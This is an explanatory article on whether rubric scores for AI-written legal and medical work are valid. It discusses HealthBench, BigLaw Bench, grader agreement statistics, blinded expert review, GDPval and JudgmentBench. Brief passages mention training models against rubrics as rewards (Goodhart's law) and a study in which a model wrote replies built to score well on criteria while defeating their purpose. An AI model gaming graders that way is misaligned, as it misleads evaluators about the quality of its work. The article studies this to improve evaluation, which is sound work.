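# Do High Rubric Scores Predict Good Professional Work? Testing Scores Against Expert Review, Error Audits and Outcomes

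## What does a rubric score measure, and what would make it valid?

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted with points, for scoring a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics, and companies that build AI systems for lawyers and clinicians have adopted them because the work these systems produce has no single right answer. A letter of advice or a reply to a worried patient can be good in several ways and can go wrong in many more. With a rubric, a grader judges the work on each criterion separately instead of deciding all at once whether it is good.

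The grader may be a person or a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. A language model that grades is called a model grader. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgment. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric gives a mark on each of several dimensions, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no propositions. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts rubric scoring with comparative judgment, which some evaluators use to judge without set criteria. The judge sees two pieces of work and picks the better one.

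Developers publish rubric scores as evidence that a system does good legal or medical work. Whether the scores support that claim depends on how people build them and what else they have checked.

### A worked example

Suppose a café owner has signed a five-year lease and wants to leave after three years. She asks a law firm whether she can, and an AI system drafts a one-page memo. The lease lets her leave if she gives written notice by 30 June and owes no rent. She has paid all her rent. A lawyer at the firm has written five criteria for grading the memo.

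| Criterion | Points | Is it met? |
|---|---|---|
| States that the lease lets the tenant leave after three years | +8 | Yes |
| Gives 30 June as the last day for notice | +6 | Yes |
| Warns that unpaid rent cancels the right to leave | +4 | No |
| Uses language that a client without legal training can follow | +2 | Yes |
| Cites a court decision that does not exist | −5 | Yes |

For the negative criterion, "yes" means that the fault is present. The rubric score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available. This memo earns 8 + 6 + 2 − 5 = 11 points out of 20, or 55%. If it had also warned about unpaid rent, it would have scored 75%, and the invented decision would have been the only reason it fell short of 100%.

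A second memo includes the warning about rent and cites nothing false, but leaves out the notice date. It earns 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 points, or 70%, and ranks above the first. Yet an owner who relied on it could miss the 30 June deadline and owe rent for two more years. With the first memo, she would have left on time, and the warning it lacked did not apply to her. The ranking also depends on the weights. If the lawyer had put 12 points on the notice date, 4 on the right to leave and 2 on each of the other positive criteria, the first memo would score 65% and the second 40%, even though every verdict stayed the same.

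Reviewers of medical care met the same difficulty sixty years ago. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005; first published in 1966) describes two point schemes for grading physicians. One gave clinical records 2 points out of 107 and therapy 9. The other gave records 30 points out of 100, and treatment and follow-up together another 30. The first scheme's designers argued that the work of reaching a diagnosis should count most because therapy cannot be rational without one. The second scheme's designers gave no justification, though Donabedian thought they could probably have argued for their weights just as persuasively. He called the choice of weights arbitrary and noted that it still lacked external confirmation.

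### HealthBench and BigLaw Bench

OpenAI's HealthBench applies this method to health conversations. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, a median of 11 per conversation. The system under test writes the next reply, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then marks which criteria the reply meets. Each criterion belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following.

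The weights run from −10 to +10, and the total is again divided by the positive points alone. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a case in which a clinician asks about a hemophilia patient with bleeding into a joint and falling blood pressure. A reply earns 10 points for telling the clinician within the first two sentences to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 if it never directs the clinician to emergency help. A reply that mentions fluids and nothing else on the list therefore scores −3 out of 25. The physicians made the failure to direct the clinician to help count twice, as a missed reward and as a penalty, so it moves the total by 20 points.

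Language models generated most of the HealthBench conversations, so most have no real patient whose recovery anyone could follow. A later version for clinicians' own queries, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports a length-adjusted score on it because the length of a response can sway automated grading.

Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, created BigLaw Bench from tasks its lawyers derived from time entries, the records lawyers use to bill clients (*Introducing BigLaw Bench*, 2024). Each task has its own rubric, which gives points for meeting requirements, weighted by their importance to the task, and deducts points for faults such as hallucinations (invented facts or sources), irrelevant material and the wrong tone or length. Harvey justifies the deductions by the human effort needed to correct errors. The answer score is the net points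 divided by the positive points available. A separate source score records whether the system backed its correct statements with an accurate reference, so a memo that states the right termination fee can still lose marks for not pointing to the clause.

Harvey describes the answer score as the percentage of a lawyer-quality work product that the model has completed. But a memo that earns 70% of the rubric points doesn't necessarily save a lawyer 70% of the work. The café owner's second memo needed one more sentence, but someone would first have had to notice that the date was missing.

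Other designers have rejected partial credit. In May 2026 Harvey released a newer benchmark with 1,250 tasks and more than 75,000 pass/fail criteria, in which a task counts as complete only if the work passes every criterion. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) argue in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* that a report identifying eight of ten risks in a deal is materially incomplete, because a missing risk could change the terms. Both café memos would fail under that rule. ClinConsensus, a Chinese medical benchmark, gives partial credit only if a response meets at least 10 of a case's 30 equally weighted criteria. Zheng and colleagues set that threshold at the average for answers written by physicians. The tenth criterion met earns the first of 21 possible points, and each additional criterion earns one more. A response that meets 15 criteria scores 50% by simple proportion,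 29% on the ClinConsensus scale and zero under all-pass grading.

The method has spread beyond these products. *PRBench* (2025) provides expert rubrics for law and finance, with legal criteria in categories such as legal accuracy and procedural correctness. Developers use rubric scores both to compare systems and as rewards that a model is trained to increase, and Grupen and colleagues name both uses for the same set of criteria. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A rubric that identifies good work may therefore stop doing so once a developer has trained a model to score well on it.

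### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how little a score changes across graders, runs or occasions. Validity is how far the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the quality it is meant to represent. If ten graders all give the café owner's second memo 70%, the score is reliable, but the memo may still not be better advice than the one that scored 55%. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. Its list of rubric failures includes missing criteria and weight placed on the wrong requirements, neither of which necessarily makes graders disagree.

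In *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, a paper on search engines and question-answering systems, Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) distinguish apparent effectiveness, which is how well a system does on an evaluation, from actual effectiveness, which is how well it does what its designers want. Validity is how close apparent effectiveness is to actual effectiveness. An evaluator can measure apparent effectiveness exactly, but validity is much harder to establish, and Thomas and colleagues observe that researchers have put relatively little effort into it.

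Predictive validity is narrower and refers to how well a score forecasts a later result measured independently of it. For the lease memos, it would mean that clients who received higher-scoring memos more often got out of their leases on time. The result has to be measured independently because a second grading with the same rubric would repeat any errors in the first.

### From a score to a result

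Psychologists and educators developed ways to examine such claims long before AI developers needed them. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, argued that validation applies to the interpretation of a test score, never to the test by itself. An interpretation is an argument from a score to a conclusion through several inferences, each resting on assumptions. Kane's example is an algebra test that a college uses to place students in either calculus or a remedial course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures that algebra, and that the cutoff is in the right place. It also assumes, usually without saying so, that the remedial course teaches algebra effectively. If it doesn't, the placement system fails its students no matter how good the test is. Kane thought such hidden assumptions did more damage than errors of logic, which are easier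 to spot.

*Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) presents Kane's later scheme for people who assess health professionals. The scheme has four inferences: from a performance to a score, from that score to performance across the whole test domain, from the test to real life, and from there to a decision. Some critics find the approach too flexible to be practical. *The interpretation-use argument* reports this objection but defends the flexibility as a good fit for assessments of varying complexity. For rubrics in law and medicine, a validity argument needs at least four links.

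First, the grader has to judge each criterion correctly. A grader who does not check the memo against the lease may give credit for a wrong date. Second, the criteria have to cover what the profession values, in roughly the right proportions. The café rubric has no criterion on whether leaving is wise, so a memo that never mentions subletting loses no points. Third, work with a higher score has to be better as a whole. Donabedian pointed out that medical care can be good in most of its parts and still be disastrous because of one vital error, and a sum of points will hide that error. Finally, better work has to lead to better results, but these also depend on much outside the memo. The owner may forget to send the notice, or the landlord may be happy to release her anyway.

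That last step crosses the line Donabedian drew between process and outcome. Process is what the practitioner did, such as taking a history or justifying a diagnosis, and outcome is what happened to the patient. A rubric score is a process measure because it grades the written work. Donabedian called outcomes "the ultimate validators" of the quality of care. He thought conformity to accepted standards had only conditional or interim validity until someone showed that the standards led to health and satisfaction. He also wanted each link in the chain from care to health tested separately, because a causal claim becomes weaker the more links it skips.

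He was equally clear about the drawbacks of outcomes. Many things besides care affect them, some take decades to appear, and a bad one does not show where the fault lay. Process may even be the better measure of whether someone practised properly, since a lawyer can argue a case well and still lose it.

The prostate-specific antigen test shows how a validity argument can hold at every step but the last. Cook and Hatala describe the test as highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Yet by 2016 medical authorities no longer widely recommended it for screening, because levels are often high in men without cancer, the test leads to needless biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often does not improve outcomes. Doctors still use it to monitor men after treatment, so the same measurement can be valid for one use but not for another.

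Four kinds of evidence bear on how a rubric score relates to a result. Agreement is how often graders give the same verdict on the same work. In a blinded whole-work review, experts judge the complete piece without using the rubric or knowing the piece's score, author or study arm. An error audit checks a sample of work already used in practice against sources and facts, to count and grade its errors. Outcome tracking follows what happens to the patient, client or case afterwards.

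| Evidence | Link it tests | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between graders | Correct judging of each criterion, in part | Graders may share a mistake |
| Blinded whole-work review | Better work as a whole; gaps in coverage may show up where experts and rubric part ways | Experts may prefer work that helps the client no more |
| Error audit | Better work as a whole, as far as accuracy goes; coverage, where the audit finds errors that no criterion addresses | Work free of errors may still be poor advice |
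| Outcome tracking | Better results | Which features of the work made the difference |

Some of these kinds of evidence are much harder to collect than others. Agreement requires only the graded work and a second grader, while outcome tracking requires real clients or patients and sometimes years of waiting. Kane noticed that researchers in educational testing studied reliability far more than validity, partly because reliability requires only test data. He warned that without guidance on which evidence matters most, people would choose by convenience, at worst "picking one 'easy' kind of evidence" and treating it as a complete answer.

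## Why does agreement between graders not show that a rubric is valid?

Agreement between graders is easy to measure, but a high figure means only that the graders read the criteria alike. Because both graders took the list of criteria as given, their agreement does not show that the criteria are the right ones.

### A criterion nobody wrote

Suppose the café owner asks her law firm whether she can give notice by email. The AI system's memo says that an email counts as written notice and cites a court decision that supports this. The decision is real, but a higher court overruled it last year.

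The firm's rubric requires the memo to answer the question directly, support the answer with a court decision, cite only decisions that exist, and use language that a client can follow. Two lawyers grade the memo separately and both mark all four criteria as met, so their agreement is 100% and so is the memo's score. But the owner sends her email on 29 June and remains bound by the lease for two more years.

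Both lawyers applied the rubric correctly, but no criterion covers whether a cited decision is still good law, so the score does not reflect it. Having ten more lawyers grade a hundred more memos would not expose this gap, because agreement is measured only on the rubric's criteria. A lawyer who read the memo without the rubric might notice at once that a cited decision was no longer good law.

The work that graders see can also be misleading. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) discusses tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) in which a language model plays the customer. In one set of tests, agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. If the simulated customers behave unlike real ones, graders can agree perfectly about conversations that would never have taken place, and their agreement would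 not show how well the agents serve real customers.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The percentage of matching verdicts can overstate even how consistently graders apply a rubric, because some verdicts match by chance. Suppose two graders each judge the same 100 criteria and mark 90 as met. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still be expected to match on about 82 criteria.

| | Grader B: met | Grader B: not met | Total |
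|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: met | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Grader A: not met | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Graders who mark nearly everything as met will often agree by chance. Suppose two graders each mark 90 out of 100 criteria as met and agree on 90 of the 100 verdicts. If they kept the same 90% rate but assigned verdicts at random, both would say "met" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would say "not met" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they would still agree 82% of the time.

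Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of verdicts on which the two graders matched, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to match by chance. For these graders, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which means they achieved 8 of the 18 percentage points of agreement possible beyond chance. In the table, grader B confirmed only 5 of the 10 faults that grader A found. Verdicts on faults are often the ones that matter most in legal and medical work.

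If each grader had marked half the criteria as met, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of work as well as on the graders, so values from different sets of work are hard to compare. If both graders mark every criterion as met, as the two lawyers did, chance agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined.

Kappa also suits only two fixed graders who sort work into unordered categories. For larger or changing panels and for ordered scales, Caban recommends related statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha, which also equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. Caban chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so this proportion does not give a rate for the whole field.

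Two physicians judged whether existing replies met each criterion in a Japanese version of HealthBench. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports that they agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51. Their disagreements did not cancel out when the points were added up. Across 78 cases, their scores for the same reply differed by an average of 0.235 on a scale where 1 is full marks.

The largest comparison of raw agreement and kappa is in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 model graders from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. One of its three test sets was MT-Bench, in which human experts compare pairs of chatbot answers and may declare a tie. On the 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons, every grader's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below its raw agreement with the experts (counting a kappa of 1 as 100 points). Gemini 3.1 Pro had the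 highest kappa, 0.51, with 85% raw agreement.

Chance agreement cannot account for the whole gap between raw agreement and kappa that Norman and colleagues attribute to it. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third. At that rate, GPT-4.1's raw agreement of 83% should give a kappa of about 0.75, but they report 0.45. Their raw percentages exclude every comparison that the human experts called a tie. The kappas probably include those ties, and if so, much of the gap comes from calculating the two figures on different sets of comparisons.

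They also found that Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, where the labels record human preferences, but the second-lowest on JudgeBench, at 0.28, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. A developer who had checked the model only against human preferences would not have known that it agreed so poorly with the correctness labels.

### How well do graders agree on HealthBench?

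OpenAI tested HealthBench's model grader against physicians on 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the data contain 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one reply with one criterion, and usually two physicians judged it.

OpenAI reported the result as a macro-F1 score. For two graders, the F1 for "met" is twice the number of cases that both marked as met, divided by the sum of their "met" totals. In the table above, that is 170/180, or 0.94. The F1 for "not met" is 10/20, or 0.50. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, here 0.72. Zheng and colleagues, who use the same measure for ClinConsensus, point out that weighting the two equally makes it less sensitive than raw agreement to an imbalance between "met" and "not met" verdicts. A grader that marked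 the right share of cases as met, but chose them at random, would score about 0.50.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-generated answers to health questions, repeated the check on 3,000 cases and got 0.707. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on clinical language models, ran a different grader, Gemma-4-31B, on the full set. Gemma scored 0.698, while the physicians scored 0.672 when compared with one another. *HealthBench* likewise found that physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time, and that the model agreed with physicians at rates in the same range.

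These results support only the claim that a model can apply the shared criteria about as consistently as a physician, and the physicians were not very consistent with each other. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases and answered "met" 77% of the time, which implies a kappa of a little under 0.4.

OpenAI's check of its grader also leaves out most of the criteria that produce a HealthBench score. When *Does the Citation Matter?* graded Google's answers with HealthBench rubrics, 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria applied to only one conversation. The remaining 15% were shared criteria, the kind on which OpenAI had tested its grader. A grader may perform differently on the two kinds. Gemma-4-31B was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the shared criteria and more lenient on the rest, so *MeditronFO* compares models only when the same grader has scored them.

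Borgohain and Mariathas investigated why the physicians disagreed. Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. They think most of the remaining 81.8% comes from how particular physicians respond to particular cases, but it also includes real differences in quality between replies, so not all of it is disagreement. When they analysed disagreement itself, the criterion being judged explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of it.

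Physicians had separately labelled some conversations as missing context or ambiguously worded. The odds that graders disagreed were about 2.5 times as high in these conversations as in those with no uncertainty. The odds were no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Better-specified cases might therefore raise agreement by removing ambiguity, although these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

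### Reliability limits validity but does not supply it

Developers who care about agreement have a sound argument on their side. A score full of random error cannot forecast anything well. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook on choosing workers, sets out the limit: the correlation between a test and a later result cannot exceed the square root of their two reliabilities multiplied together. The full relation is:

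observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome)

The true correlation is the correlation that error-free measurements would show. Each reliability is a number from 0 to 1, usually estimated by correlating repeated measurements of the same thing. A developer cannot put a kappa directly into the formula, because kappa is a different statistic.

Suppose a rubric score has a reliability of 0.81, and reviewers' ratings of how patients fared have a reliability of 0.49. Even if the rubric captured exactly what helps patients, the observed correlation would be about 0.63, the square root of 0.81 × 0.49. If the true correlation were 0.5, the observed correlation would be about 0.32. If the rubric measured something unrelated to how patients fared, the observed correlation would be about zero, however reliable the score.

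Averaging several graders' scores can raise the limit on how strongly they correlate with an outcome. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes a 1968 experiment in which 17 law professors in the United States each marked one set of essays, with no marking guide to follow. Reliability was 0.58 for one professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17. One professor's grades could therefore correlate at most 0.76 with a perfectly measured outcome, and the average at most 0.98. Averaging removed most of the random differences between professors, but any belief they all shared about what makes a good essay, right or wrong, still affected the average.

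The formula assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. If the same physician grades a reply and later rates the patient's recovery, a favourable first impression could raise both numbers and make the rubric look predictive.

Education researchers have long disputed whether validity always requires reliability. In 1994 Pamela Moss asked, in the title of an article, whether there can be validity without reliability. Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied that the answer depends on what reliability means. Validity is possible without reliability if the term means only correlations between graders and similar statistics, but not if it means that the evidence is credible enough for the conclusion drawn from it.

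Graders can disagree and still provide good evidence. If a law firm asked a tax specialist and a property specialist to assess the same memo, they might give very different marks because each sees problems in the memo that the other misses. A partner who heard both could still reach a sound judgment. But inconsistency is still a fault in a model grader that gives the same memo 40% on Monday and 80% on Tuesday, because nothing in the memo explains the difference.

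### Consistent graders can be wrong together

Random error lowers agreement. An error that every grader makes, or that one grader makes every time, can raise it.

Norman and colleagues found that a single grader can be consistent and still biased. They ran the same comparisons three to five times and showed each pair of answers in both orders. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest in the study, yet it changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs when the two answers swapped places. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and changed 12% of its verdicts. Both graders were partly responding to an answer's position, and did so almost identically on every run. Other graders with high reliability had little of this bias, so high reliability did not indicate whether a grader was biased.

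*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders notice when the thing they are supposed to judge has changed. The graders judged whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. The researchers made small edits to the claims. Some edits changed only the presentation, such as the formatting or the order of clauses. Others made the claim broader or more certain, for example by changing "may improve performance in this basin" to a statement about all basins, or by deleting "may".

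Three people independently judged 478 edited pairs without knowing which version was the edit. The researchers kept an edit only if at least two of the three agreed that it had the intended effect, and dropped two kinds of presentation edit on which people disagreed too often. That left 246 real changes and 96 cosmetic ones. To compare the graders fairly, the researchers set each grader's threshold so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the cosmetic edits.

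On average, the seven model graders kept their verdicts after 94.5% of cosmetic edits but changed them after only 31.9% of real changes. The best grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of real changes. Graders were especially likely to miss added certainty. Removing a hedge changed the verdict 21% of the time, compared with 44.5% for strengthening a quantifier. The study did not test legal or medical advice, but this weakness would matter there because the difference between "may" and "will" can decide what a client or patient does. Some graders may also have noticed a change that was too small to move them across the threshold for a different verdict.

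Chen and colleagues also prove that neither figure limits the other. For example, a grader that gives everything the same verdict is perfectly stable but never responds to a real change. Two graders that both give that verdict would always agree.

If the wording of a criterion sways graders, two of them can agree without either having judged the reply properly, and this may happen with medical rubrics. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took HealthBench criteria and had one model write two replies for each, one meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. A small model grader, Qwen2.5-7B, gave opposite verdicts in the expected direction for only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Some of the replies may not have done what they were meant to do, and stronger graders would probably do better. But classifiers given only the text of a criterion, never the reply,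 also predicted the grader's verdicts better than chance. Part of that may be because some criteria are harder to meet.

Adding graders helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose the law firm adds the missing criterion, that every cited decision must still be good law. Two model graders with no access to a legal database may both rely on older training material and mark the overruled decision as sound, in which case the second verdict adds no information to the first.

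Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap for nine models from seven families. On 1,000 items, each model decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with equally correlated errors could not raise that above about 2.6.

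The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, barely above the best single model's 71.8%. Independent graders with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong for 9.1% of items, whereas nine independent graders of that quality would almost never all be wrong together. The items were short language problems on which people often disagree, so the figure of two votes may not apply to legal or medical rubrics. A developer can repeat the calculation on any task that has an answer key from outside the panel.

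In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 model graders graded the same 15 Thai bar-exam essays. Every grader had the question, the official grading regulation and the official answer. The regulation settled how to grade ten of the essays, and on those ten the examiners agreed with each other as closely as a core group of three models did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 for each group.

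The other five answers concerned a company director's authority to bind the company. Some candidates had reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the code, and the regulation does not specify how many points to deduct for that omission. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. The examiners' alpha on these five answers was −0.34, worse than chance. Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores in or near the lenient range and three fell in between. One came close to the strict examiner but did not consistently score in the strict range.

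Across all 15 answers, the three core models had an alpha of 0.77 and the examiners 0.36. The difference came from one question, on which the models mostly took the same side of a dispute that the regulation leaves open, so the higher alpha does not show that the models graded better. The strict examiner may be an outlier, but neither the models' agreement with one another nor a study of three examiners and 15 answers can settle that.

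### Raising agreement by measuring less

When graders disagree over a vague criterion, a developer can improve the rubric by clarifying the criterion, but deleting it is easier.

Suppose a rubric for legal advice has ten criteria. Eight are simple checks, such as whether the memo states a date, and graders agree on each of them 95% of the time. The other two are whether the advice suits the client's interests and whether it weighs the risks properly, and graders agree on each of those 60% of the time. Dropping these two criteria raises average agreement from 88% to 95%, but the rubric then no longer measures whether the advice is good.

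A developer who deleted the most disputed criteria from HealthBench would remove important ones first. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed most often on criteria about whether a reply asks for missing context it needs (30.0% of cases) and whether it sends people to emergency care when they need it (25.8%), and least often on criteria about hedging (19.2%).

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics from six methods for grading general chatbot replies. The rubric with the highest agreement between model graders (alpha 0.58) had only four criteria, and its scores varied in three independent ways. Another rubric had slightly lower agreement (alpha 0.51) but about 26 criteria, and its scores varied in 18 independent ways. This shows that choosing a rubric by agreement alone could mean choosing the one that measures least. The comparison does not show the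 effect of removing criteria to raise agreement, because nobody had shortened the first rubric for that purpose.

Roy and colleagues also rewrote criteria from their own method to make them harder to exploit. To test the changes, another model wrote replies designed to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose. The rewrite reduced the share of these replies that succeeded from 46.4% to 36.0%, but agreement also fell, from 0.531 to 0.519. A more aggressive rewrite reduced the success rate to 29.9% and agreement to 0.488. If agreement were the only measure, both rewrites would appear to have made the criteria worse.

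### Agreement with independent experts

Agreement is better evidence when the two sides judge by different methods. If experts who have never seen the rubric rank memos in roughly the same order as the rubric scores do, the match is unlikely to come from the rubric's wording. These experts can also penalise a memo for citing an overruled decision, even if the rubric does not cover that error. Caban accepts agreement with an outside human reference as the standard test of a grader but considers it imperfect, because it shows consistency with the reference rather than correctness. Nagl similarly treats agreement with human graders as evidence of validity, not proof.

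Agreement with human votes is weaker evidence that a grader can judge content if the grader could have reached it another way. Chen and colleagues built a predictor that used only surface features of two answers, such as length, punctuation and formatting. It matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, where guessing would match 50%. The voters may still have judged content, because better answers may also tend to look different. But matching two thirds of those votes would not show that a model grader could judge content.

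The choice of experts also matters. A developer who picked a model grader for its agreement with the Thai examiners' average marks would favour the lenient reading, because two of the three examiners held it. Experts' judgments also sometimes differ from rubric scores. In JudgmentBench, which Nagl cites, attorneys comparing answers in pairs recovered the intended order of quality better than rubric scores did.

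## Do experts who judge the whole work agree with the rubric?

Experts sometimes agree with the rubric. In a 2026 comparison of medical AI systems, HealthBench scores and blinded clinicians' judgments ranked five systems in nearly the same order. But in JudgmentBench, lawyers' paired comparisons and rubric scores gave very different results. The weight each result deserves depends on how the researchers ran the review.

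### How to run a blinded review

Suppose the café owner's law firm wants to know whether its rubric picks out the better memos. It could give property lawyers the two original memos, which scored 55% and 70%, and ask which they would rather send to the client. The reviewers should practise in the relevant field, and they need the lease as well as the memos. Without it, they might not realise that the second memo leaves out the notice date.

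The firm should hide who or what wrote each memo and how it scored, and show the memos in random order. A lawyer who knows a colleague wrote a memo may read it more charitably.

Reviewers should not see the rubric either, because it would tell them what to look for. They would check for a warning about unpaid rent, for example, and the firm would get a second rubric score instead of an independent judgment. A lawyer who has scored a memo with the rubric will probably remember the criteria, so the firm needs different lawyers for scoring and reviewing, or at least needs to give each lawyer different memos for the two tasks.

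The firm can ask reviewers for absolute ratings, such as a mark out of ten for each memo, or for paired comparisons, in which they pick the better of two memos. Ratings depend on what each reviewer thinks a seven means, and a strict reviewer will mark everything down. In a paired comparison, strictness affects both memos equally and cancels out. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone argued in 1927 that people distinguish between two things more reliably than they assign a value to one. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of how experts judge paintings, supports this. The experts were more consistent when comparing pairs than when giving ratings in at least 14 of the 15 combinations of painting category and artistic dimension studied.

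But when reviewers choose between two memos, one wins even if both are bad. Nagl objects that a bare preference ranks an answer against others but provides neither reasons nor a grade that would stay the same if the other answers changed. A firm can partly solve this by including an experienced lawyer's memo as a fixed point of comparison, asking reviewers for written reasons, and letting them say that neither memo is fit to send.

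### How comparisons become a ranking

The simplest summary is a win rate, the share of comparisons that a piece of work wins. It can mislead if some memos faced weaker opponents than others. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this by giving each piece of work a strength, θ, and choosing the strengths that best fit all the comparisons together:

probability that A beats B = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB)

Suppose lawyers prefer memo A to memo B three times out of four (odds of 3 to 1) and B to memo C two times out of three (2 to 1). The model multiplies the odds and predicts that lawyers would prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared those two. This assumes that all the memos lie on a single scale of quality. If lawyers preferred A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its tone, no set of strengths would fit their preferences.

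### GDPval

For OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, each based on real work and taking an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the work of AI systems with that of a human expert. These reviewers saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work and gave written reasons. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every system attempted each task three times, and three reviewers judged each attempt.

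Every comparison included a human expert's work, so the results give some indication of absolute quality as well as rank. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven systems in the 2025 paper, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. Reviewers agreed with one another 71% of the time.

The blinding was imperfect because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style, so reviewers may have recognised some systems. Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

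Appearance also influenced the results. Claude did especially well on formatting and slide layout, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude's advantage disappeared on plain text. Good formatting is part of professional work, but we can't tell from a reviewer's overall preference how much is due to the layout rather than the advice.

GDPval's tasks also come with all the context a professional needs. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval to go along with real usefulness, but they note that its tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. A system can therefore win on them without showing that it would notice a missing fact and ask the client for it.

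Patwardhan and colleagues presented GDPval at a machine-learning conference in 2026. GDPval-AA, a newer version from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, runs the 220 public tasks on any language model and grades the results automatically, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. This makes frequent comparisons affordable but removes the human experts, so the rankings depend on how well an automatic grader matches their judgments. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and OpenAI did not consider it a full substitute for them.

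GDPval's expert comparisons do not use a rubric, so they cannot show whether a rubric is valid. Testing that requires applying both expert comparison and a rubric to the same kind of work.

### JudgmentBench

Yang and colleagues tested this for legal work. They took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench and Harvey's rubrics for them, and recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US firms, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company.

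To compare rubric scoring and pairwise comparison fairly, the researchers needed a standard of quality that came from neither. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents at three levels, which they called excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions raised or lowered analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance together. For each task, a lawyer saw one document from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, never both. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

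| Result | Paired comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Pairs placed in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks on which "excellent" ranked above "intermediate" overall | 97% | 57% |
| Median minutes per judgment | 1.9 | 4.7 |

A rank correlation of 1 means the three levels came out in the intended order, and random orders would average 0. Guessing would give 50% for the share of pairs.

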